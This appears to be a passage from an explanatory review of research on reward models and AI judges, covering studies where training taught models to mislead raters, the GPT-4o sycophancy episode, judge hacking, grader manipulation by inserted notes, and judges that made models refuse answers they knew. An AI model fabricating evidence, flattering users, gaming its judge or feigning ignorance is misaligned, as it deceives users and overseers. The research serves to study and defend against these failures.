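The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote an argument for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. This imitated the programmers'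 habit of trying a few easy cases, and it matched their verdicts better than full correctness did.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs the model produced before and after training. Readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which version had produced an output.

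| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

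Evaluators approved the trained models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first row, evaluators judged the trained model's outputs less accurately than a coin toss would have. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there came from more convincing mistakes. Reduced effort by the evaluators does not explain it either, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

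Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. On a question about academic publishing, it supported a wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote hard-to-follow code, so evaluators depended more on their own three to five tests. Some of its programs passed all of those tests but failed most of the official ones.

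Wen and colleagues repeated the training with the true reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than before, but their overall approval rose only slightly or even fell. In the reading task, the new reward did not depend on the arguments, which stayed unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

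Later work casts doubt on how typical the original training was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that in the reading task the reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the passage. The model being trained received only the opening of each passage, which in about 87% of cases was too little to determine the correct answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to give the same letter for almost every question.

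As with the village church, the reward model's input did not depend on which answer was true, so it could reward only how the argument sounded. The answerer usually had no way to determine which answer was true either. Wen's team told Chandna and colleagues that it had deliberately limited the information because human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the full passages either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids and that the original paper did not mention the restriction.

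They then gave both models the full passages, replaced the original model with a newer one, and prompted it to reason before answering. Training with a reward model based on general human preferences raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original setup. To isolate the effect of the passages, they kept the other changes but shortened the text again, and accuracy remained close to chance. In this experiment, a preference reward favored true answers once the reward model had the evidence, and the answerer learned to give them.

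Some of the original findings still hold after the correction. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the tests with people, so it is unknown whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They found milder problems in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but did not rerun that experiment. The human results still show that training with a reward model that cannot check the facts can produce a model that misleads people who have the facts in front of them but little time to read, though they are much weaker evidence that ordinary preference training does so.

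### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case from a widely used product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

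OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's early assessment of why an update made its model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can sometimes favor agreeable answers, but it did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the new reward.

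The weights in such a mixture could change which answer training favors. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest correction 0.5 higher than an agreeable falsehood, while user feedback scores the falsehood 0.8 higher. If user feedback has 20% of the total weight, the correction leads by 0.24. If it has 50%, the falsehood leads by 0.15. The lead switches at about 38%, even though neither reward has become worse.

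OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. That trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it shared the bias of the reward it was supposed to check. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable results from users. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and it began adding one after it withdrew the update.

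## What tests of AI judges show

An AI judge has often learned more facts than the human rater it replaces, and it can read a long passage in seconds. It is also cheap enough for developers to have it mark every answer a model writes during training. But it learned from much the same text as the model it judges and may have picked up the same errors. If so, it will accept mistakes an informed person would catch.

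Like a human judge, an AI judge without an answer key can reward an answer only for seeming plausible. A true answer gets a higher reward only where the judge's verdict depends on which answer is true. When questions do have a key, researchers can hide it, train a model on the judge's verdicts, and then compare those verdicts with the truth.

### A hidden answer check

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran this experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with whole-number answers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, both wrote the answers and judged them. In each of two rounds of training, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions. It then judged each answer separately, with the working visible, and gave a score from 0 to 1 for whether the final number was correct. Answers that scored at least 0.5 were accepted. Zhou paired accepted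 answers with rejected ones to the same question and used direct preference optimization to make answers like the accepted ones more likely.

Zhou also compared every final number with the official solution. Neither the training nor the judge used the results of this check. On 1,319 new questions, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, averaged over three runs. The share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

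The answerer's wrong answers had become more convincing, though its accuracy had not fallen. The wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter on average than before and cleanly structured, with mistakes in the arithmetic. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, the judge still accepted about 90% of answers and accuracy did not change.

In Zhou's comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised the judge's pass rate by 14 percentage points without improving accuracy. Zhou traced this to the verdicts with a control experiment that kept the questions and training method but marked answers as preferred when they matched the official solution. Accuracy then rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy changed by less than 1 point.

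Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found a similar pattern with a different training method and judges that did not change during training. Wang tested 12 combinations of answerer and judge. Average accuracy on new questions did not rise by more than 4 points in any of them, while the judge's acceptance rate rose in all 11 for which Wang recorded it. One question asked how many pictures three children drew in total. The answerer correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a judge almost five times its size accepted the answer.

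With weak judges, accuracy collapsed. One answerer's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, by which time its judge, a 1-billion-parameter model, accepted practically all of its answers. Stronger judges accepted fewer wrong answers. Late in training, the best one accepted about half of them, compared with 76–99% for the others. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger of the two answerers improved by about 5 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain, so the judge may not be the only reason the smaller one's accuracy failed to rise.

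Both experiments measured accuracy, which is not quite the same as truthfulness, the subject of the incentive test. The answerer in Zhou's experiment may have had no better answer to report on the 80% of questions it got wrong. The collapse in Wang's experiment is closer to a loss of truthfulness, because the model had been giving correct answers and training replaced them with wrong ones that the judge accepted.

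### Why the gap depends on accuracy

The difference between a judge's pass rate and the true accuracy has a simple formula. Let a be the answerer's accuracy, t the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The pass rate is

a × t + (1 − a) × f.

Subtracting a gives the gap:

(1 − a) × f − a × (1 − t).

The first term counts the wrong answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the correct answers it rejects. Before training, a was 0.209, t was 0.964 and f was 0.651, so the pass rate was 0.201 + 0.515 = 0.716 and the gap was 0.507. In the most conservative of Zhou's three runs, training raised f to 0.906 and left t almost unchanged, so the gap grew to about 0.72. The gap averaged 0.735 over the three runs.

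The difference between t and f, which is how much more reward a correct answer earns on average than a wrong one, fell from 0.31 to 0.06. By the end of training, an answerer that found the correct answer would have gained little by giving it instead of a wrong one.

No judge can accept more than 100% of answers, so f cannot exceed 1 and the gap cannot exceed 1 − a. This ceiling is true by arithmetic, though Zhou presents it as a falsifiable prediction. The experiments show how close training came to the ceiling.

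| Answerer and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, math without extended reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, math without extended reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, math with reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

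Zhou deliberately lowered the accuracy in the first two rows by requiring a short, fixed format that kept the model from reasoning at length, so that it would make many mistakes on easy problems. The effect was much smaller when the model could reason. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that invite common misconceptions, the judge accepted slightly fewer answers than were true. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The 94% pass rate at 20% accuracy therefore comes from a model working beyond its ability, and such a gap should not be expected on questions that the answerer usually gets right.

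Hard questions can produce a large gap even without any restriction on reasoning. Zhou had a 1.7-billion-parameter model write programs for recent coding problems after reasoning freely, and used the same model to judge them. With one program per problem, the gap was 20 points. When the judge chose from sixteen programs per problem, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the official tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Selection amplifies human raters' biases in the same way.

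The effect does not always occur, even when accuracy is low. Zhou repeated the math experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both answerer and judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of the five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Other judges accept the same errors

If the answerer had only learned its own judge's quirks, a different judge would catch the errors. Zhou tested this by showing the math answers to models that were not used in the training. The table gives the results for the most conservative run.

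| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Panel of the first three, which must all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although the increase for the Llama model was modest. A panel that required all three judges to agree was hardly stricter than its strictest member. Averaged over the three runs, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers. Of the 255 wrong answers that all three judges accepted only after training, 117 replaced answers that none of them had accepted.

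A panel works well if its members make unrelated mistakes, but these judges all responded to how plausible an answer looked. Suppose each of three judges accepts 90% of polished wrong answers and 10% of clumsy ones, and half of the wrong answers are polished. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers. All three accept 36.5% of them, nearly all polished, compared with 12.5% if their mistakes were unrelated. If training makes every wrong answer polished, all three accept 73%.

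A majority vote has the same weakness. Zhou proves that if every judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, every voting rule in which an extra vote can only help an answer shares this weakness. Training directly on the panel's unanimous verdict raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which had no role in that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

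Stronger judges share mistakes too. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, choose the better answer in 400 pairs. Each was right 91–93% of the time. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their mistakes had been unrelated, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely more often than a single judge. Adding eight other models, five of them much weaker, made the panel's mistakes more varied but lowered its accuracy to 91.5%. The study did not involve training an answerer, so the judges shared these mistakes before anything had been optimized to fool them. Shared errors are also a concern for peer prediction, which rewards a report according to how it relates to other reports.

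### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself before giving a verdict, but it still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing the two, and to accept the model's answer only if they matched. With this requirement, the judge accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer throughout.

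That test used only 128 questions, but a larger one gave almost the same result. Zhou had the judge solve all 1,319 questions without seeing the answerer's solutions. The judge's answers matched 1.0% of the trained model's wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

The rule works because a judge that reaches its answer independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. The rate at which it accepts wrong answers therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here. Under the weaker instruction, the judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times that limit. Zhou infers that seeing the answer had influenced what the judge presented as its own calculation.

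The judge now effectively grades answers against its own solution. When that solution is correct, a truthful answerer that knows it gets the highest reward. On other questions, an answerer can still get a higher reward by repeating mistakes it can learn to predict from the judge, although there are fewer of these than before.

This was an easy case for the method because the model solved 93% of the problems as a judge, far more than as an answerer in the restrictive format. On the coding problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge usually got its own solution wrong, and committing to a solution first widened the gap from 59 to 64 points. An 8-billion-parameter judge did better, and the same step narrowed its gap from 38 to 23 points. The rule also requires final answers that can match exactly, which essays and advice do not have.

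Zhou then based the training reward on the judge's independent answers. Across three runs, this reward gave credit to none of about 380 wrong answers. The answerer no longer learned to write convincing errors, but its accuracy hardly changed.

When a judge writes a critique before its verdict, the critique starts from the answer being judged. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared critique-first and verdict-first judges on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Training with verdict-first judges produced the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons. The researchers suggest that a mistaken critique can mislead a weaker judge. They measured success by a stronger model's rubric scores, which do not directly measure truth.

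### What carries over to new questions

If a judge wrongly rewards some false answers, the model being trained might learn to give false answers in general, or only to repeat those ones. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, examined this in 814 training runs with two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered short factual questions from memory or said "I don't know". Each run trained a model on 750 questions and tested it on roughly as many new ones.

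An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. With a perfect answer key, a model with 70% confidence in its answer would average 0.7 points by answering, so it should answer, while one with 40% confidence should abstain. With a judge, the average score depends on how likely the judge is to accept the answer. A model with full confidence in a correct answer would still score higher on average by saying "I don't know" if the judge is more likely than not to reject that answer.

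Models trained with rewards from an AI judge gave wrong answers that this judge accepted more often than other judges did, but mostly on the training questions. The difference was 34 percentage points on those questions and 3 points on new ones, about 9% as large.

Yue and Vance built a grader that accepted a fixed 35% of wrong answers, chosen arbitrarily so that there was no pattern to learn. After the model trained with this grader, the grader accepted 83–85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorized which ones were accepted. On new questions, the grader accepted 35–36% of the model's wrong answers, as expected by chance.

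Training on correct verdicts did not generalize much better to new questions. Models trained with the answer key chose which new questions to answer no better than the untrained model did when it sampled 32 answers per question and abstained where they disagreed most. Using the grader's knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred.

### How a judge's doubt spreads

A judge's doubts about a whole category of questions did carry over. Judges that accept any answer they consider more likely right than wrong teach a model to answer almost everything, so Yue and Vance also tested stricter judges. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, rejected any answer it rated below about 98% likely to be correct at that setting. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it rated that answer 96% likely to be correct.

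The training questions included twelve capitals of former states that Llama had answered correctly, and this judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly and that were not in the training questions. It did so for only about 1% of the present-day capitals it had answered correctly. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right capital for 94% of the ones it now refused, so training had not removed the knowledge.

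Strictness explains part of the loss. An answer key removed about half of these capitals when it also rejected enough correct answers at random to make the model abstain about as often. To isolate the effect of the category, Yue and Vance copied a judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers.

| How many answers the grader accepts | Former-state capitals refused with all twelve accepted | With all twelve rejected |
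|---|---|---|
| As many as the answer key | 5% | 90% |
| 35% of answers | 31% | 97% |

In the stricter case, rejecting four of the twelve raised the share from 31% to 85%. At the strictest setting, Llama also refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its judge would have accepted.

Taking a majority vote of five judges did not prevent this. At the same strictness, the panel rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers and led the two models to refuse to name 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they knew. Such a loss does not show up in overall accuracy and abstention rates, because the judges' rejections and random rejections of equal strictness produced nearly the same totals.

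These results qualify the claim that a flawed reward teaches a model to give false answers in general. Rewarding the model for one false capital taught it that false capital and little else. The model did generalize patterns it could detect in a new question, such as the mention of a former state, or in the form of its own answer. For example, a grader that rewarded long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs.

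This also explains why the more convincing errors in Zhou's experiment appeared on new questions. A worked solution has a style that the answerer can reuse on any problem, but an answer of a few words has little room for style. A user's stated opinion is visible in the prompt, so rewarding agreement with it could well affect answers to new questions too, although Yue and Vance did not test this.

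Saying "I don't know" about a capital one knows is untruthful, because it understates what the evidence supports. The strict judges therefore caused a failure of the incentive test, through excessive doubt rather than false claims. Yue and Vance found that a model could avoid most of this doubt by grading itself. They sampled 32 answers from the model before training and rewarded the answer that at least 20 of them agreed on. If no answer reached 20, they rewarded "I don't know". This method matched the answer key to within 0.2 points out of 100 on average, and the models declined to name only about a tenth of the former-state capitals they knew. Because the method rewards whatever the model already tends to answer, it failed to discourage errors in one of six cases, where the model was overconfident.

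The reassuring result about wrong answers depends partly on light optimization. When Yue and Vance removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model, 22–94% of the answers to new questions changed, and accuracy fell by half in two runs with a lenient judge. They studied only short factual answers.

### Judges that compare two answers

The training experiments with hidden answer keys all used judges that scored one answer at a time. Many preference rewards come from judges that compare two answers, which can get more information from the same judge. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested GPT-5 both ways on 7,000 pairs. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in 60% of pairs when it scored them separately, but declared a tie in only 4% when it compared them directly. Choosing by direct comparison achieved 61% of the possible improvement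 over a random choice, compared with 21% for separate scores.

Landesberg measured improvement by general quality ratings, so the result does not establish that comparison favors truthful answers. Many tests of judges have this limitation. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), for instance, counts a verdict as accurate if it matches the human annotators' preference.

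*JudgeBench* (2024) introduced a more relevant test, with pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is wrong. They cover knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. Many strong models of the time, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing. Judges have improved greatly since then. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, reports these results on 350 of the pairs, without a reference answer:

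| Judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% |

Reasoning helped a small judge even more, raising Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy from 65.6% to 84.0%. This agrees with Zhou's finding that a judge detects errors far better when it works out the answer itself.

A reference answer can replace that work. Subramanian also tested 14 inexpensive models that return a probability without writing any text. They chose correctly 67–85% of the time when they compared two answers without help. When GPT-5.6 wrote a short reference answer for each question, 11 of them reached 90–93%. However, the models with a reference also used a different method, checking each answer separately against the reference instead of comparing the two answers.

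*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on the same comparisons while changing only the reference answer. Experts in business and finance marked answers to questions in their field and to a set of math and reasoning problems. The researchers then gave the judges 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

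| | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer as reference | Expert's answer as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions GPT-4o could answer | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Questions GPT-4o could not answer | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o was a reliable judge mainly on questions it could answer correctly itself. Using its own answer as a reference improved its judgments on those questions and worsened them on the others. Zhou found the same weakness when a model that was poor at programming wrote its own solution before judging. Giving GPT-4o an expert's answer instead largely solved the problem. But a reference helps only if it is correct, and when Krumdick and colleagues checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the benchmark MT-Bench, they found 15 with wrong results or invalid reasoning.

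A judge that is accurate on prepared pairs may still choose wrongly when answers are optimized to win. In *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025), all 14 judges gave incorrect math solutions higher scores when persuasive language was added, and the language also influenced judges comparing two solutions. Subramanian inserted a note to the evaluator in the wrong answer of each pair. The note overturned at most 2.3% of the correct choices made by the Claude and GPT judges, but 17–49% of those made by nine of the 14 inexpensive models.

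During training, many pairs also contain no correct answer. Suppose an answerer has a 20% chance of being right each time it answers, and a judge compares two of its answers to the same question. Both are wrong 64% of the time, and exactly one is right 32% of the time. Even a judge that always recognizes the truth must decide most comparisons on some other quality. A correct answer still gets the highest reward if the answerer finds it, but when both answers are wrong, training favors the more convincing one. At 80% accuracy, only 4% of pairs contain two wrong answers, so this problem, like the gap in Zhou's experiments, is much smaller for a capable answerer.

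Zhou's main conclusion therefore probably also applies to judges that compare answers, especially on questions that neither the answerer nor the judge can solve. The evidence is indirect, because none of these pairwise tests trained an answerer on the judge's choices and then checked its answers against a hidden answer key.

The spread of doubt is less likely to affect pairwise comparisons in the same way. If a judge doubts every answer about former states equally, both scores fall by the same amount and the comparison doesn't change. The doubt would matter when one answer is "I don't know", since a doubtful judge may prefer that to a correct answer.

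## Giving the rater more evidence

Several fixes keep the preference reward but change what the rater sees. For these to work, the new evidence must depend on which answer is true and be strong enough to change a rater's wrong opinion. It must also be outside the answerer's control, or training will favor answers that make the evidence look good.

### Rating advice after its consequences

People usually rate advice before they have acted on it. If a chatbot tells a shopper that a television has 8K resolution, the shopper rates the conversation while expecting to own an 8K television. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking for the rating after the shopper has found out what the television can do. Because real outcomes take time and can hurt people, the method uses simulated ones.

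The chatbot answers the user's questions, and the user decides what to buy. A language model then simulates the outcome of that decision. The user sees the simulated outcome before rating the conversation, and developers train on these ratings in the usual way.

The gain comes from changing whose beliefs enter the rating. Let s be the state of the world, such as which features each television has, and z the user's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the value of what follows when that user acts in that world. An immediate rating reflects

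Σ b(s | z) × U(s, z), summed over all states s,

where b(s | z) is the probability the user gives to s after the conversation. A hindsight rating replaces this with the simulator's probability P(s):

Σ P(s) × U(s, z).

The chatbot influences z, so in the first formula a false claim can raise the probability of worlds where the purchase turns out well. In the second formula, the chatbot can only influence what the user does. The developers keep P(s) independent of the chatbot's answer by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

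Suppose a purchase is worth 1 if the television has the required feature, −1 if it does not, and 0 if the user buys nothing. The chatbot falsely says that a television has the feature, and the user becomes 95% sure of it. The immediate rating of the lie is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, while an honest answer would lead the user to buy nothing and be rated 0. If the simulator assigns only a 10% chance that the television has the feature, the hindsight rating of the lie is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, which is lower than the honest answer's 0.

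### The shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop with ten kinds of product. A customer chose among three items, each with a price and eight features, and had one absolute requirement. The chatbot, but not the customer, could see the full list of features, some of which were marked as unspecified. A large language model played the customer, compared conversations with two chatbots, and supplied 10,000 preferences for training.

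They measured the true value of a purchase separately. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an item without the required feature scored −1, and buying a suitable item scored the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. The table shows the results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model after reinforcement learning.

| Ratings used in training | Average satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Average true value |
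|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, 70-billion-parameter simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Under immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true value fell. In one conversation, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended the cheapest television to a customer who needed 8K resolution, although the chatbot's list gave no resolution for that model. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the cheapest one that had 8K. The same pattern appeared in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

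The researchers then recruited 200 people. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Each person rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement, and buyers could return the item.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
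| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The values in the first row are almost equal, so a developer who looked only at immediate ratings could not have told which chatbot was misleading its customers. Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a separate set of hallucination tests, average accuracy was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

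### What hindsight depends on

The chatbot cannot distort the simulator's outcome, but it can learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator in the earlier example wrongly gave the television a 90% chance of having the feature, the lie would get a reward of 0.8 and the honest answer would still get 0. Using an independent simulator therefore removes one reason to mislead, but does not ensure that the truthful answer gets the highest reward. The small simulator's success is encouraging, but the shop was an easy case because a product's features determine whether a purchase was good. Without information from the parish history, a simulator could not judge an answer about the village church any better than the rater could.

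The outcome must also reveal the false claim. In one case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model did, and the customer bought it. The customer then learned that its racks were adjustable and had no reason to complain. Hindsight covered only the purchased item, so the rater saw the same thing whether or not the chatbot was honest about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also tried telling the customer about every item, which brought satisfaction and true value closer together.

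Finally, the simulation has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on how much consequences after step N can change a comparison between two courses of events. Suppose each step is worth between 0 and 1 and counts 10% less than the one before. Later consequences can then shift the comparison by up to 1.1 points if the simulation stops after 20 steps, but by less than 0.05 if it stops after 50. One simulated evening is enough to judge a television's resolution, but judging advice about a pension may take decades of simulated life.

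### Showing an AI judge the source or the answer

Someone could look up the answers to many questions now, without waiting. If the judge is an AI, developers can add the relevant document to its prompt.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The answering system had three passages, one of which gave a price range per square foot, but it replied that the passages did not contain the cost. A judge given only this cautious reply found no error in three attempts, but it found the error when it was also given the passages.

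Access to the source mattered more than the quality of the judge. Kumar and colleagues compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest. In a test of whether claims were supported by a source, the judges scored 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it (chance is 50%). With only the most relevant 11% of the source, they found 98% as many errors as with all of it. But a plausible but wrong document raised the number of false complaints about an error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9.

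Developers can also give the judge a reference answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tested 11 judges on pairs of answers that people had compared. The judges agreed with the human choice 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% of the time with a reference written by GPT-4o and a prompt explaining how to use it, for example to check facts. With earlier prompts that included a reference but gave less guidance, agreement was only 74–75%. Models trained on the guided judge's choices also scored about 4 to 5 points higher on benchmarks than models trained without references. These benchmarks measure general quality, so some of the gain may come from style.

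A reference suits questions with one right answer. Kumar and colleagues found that, for news summaries, adding a correct reference summary to the source article cancelled 82% of the improvement in precision (the share of a judge's complaints that identify real errors). Perhaps the judge counted acceptable differences from the reference as errors.

A judge can also ignore a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told the judges to mark answers by the reference. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The test is artificial, since rejecting an absurd reference is arguably sensible, but the same behavior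 would lead to wrong marks when the reference is right and the judge's knowledge is out of date. This matters less when the judge has no firm belief, which may be why the experts' answers helped GPT-4o so much on questions it could not answer.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that LLM judges can reward an answer for superficial patterns even when they are given the correct answer, although retraining the judge greatly reduces this.

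### Helping people check sources

A person can read a source too, but finding it takes time. An AI system can do the searching, but it may also end up making the decision. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied this with 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted relevant passages, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

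Jain and colleagues varied how much of the fact-checker's work people could see when judging these hard sentences. Search results and quoted passages raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the fact-checker got right and did not fall on those it got wrong. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict did better still where it was right, at 84–86%. Compared with unaided people, however, they were significantly less accurate where it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

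Raters who follow an assistant's verdict repeat its mistakes, and an answerer can learn to predict those mistakes, which can weaken the incentive to be truthful. When raters see quoted passages instead, they decide for themselves, and the answerer cannot control what the web pages contain.

In a larger follow-up with quoted passages, the majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, compared with 71.3% for unaided people in the first round. The majority figure is more useful here because a true statement tends to win only if most raters recognize it. The reward would still favor the wrong answer on about one hard sentence in six. Practice may also explain part of the improvement, since experienced raters in a later round did just as well without the passages. Seeing the full output with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

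### AI-written critiques

A rater who is given a source still has to find the fault in the answer, whereas a rater who is given a critique only has to confirm the fault it describes. In the experiments Leike described, critiques helped people find more flaws but did not clearly improve their verdicts.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested critiques on exam questions that were too hard for most of their 32 annotators. On the mathematics questions, annotators working alone got 44% right, those who compared two answers from a large model got 69%, and those who also saw two AI critiques of the answers got 70%. Critiques helped more on an English exam with answers from a smaller model, raising accuracy from 59% to 67%. Adding critiques of the critiques did not help in either case. Much of the benefit therefore came from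 seeing competing answers, which a rater in a pairwise comparison already sees.

AI judges gain more from a critique when the critic knows something they do not. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed an answer, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. In three of the five pairings, the judge was substantially better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the critic than with the proposer alone, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, the critic made no difference.

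The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked its claims, for instance by working through a proposed counterexample. In the two pairings without a gain, the judges did much less checking of their own after a critique. Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the study did not train the proposer against the judge.

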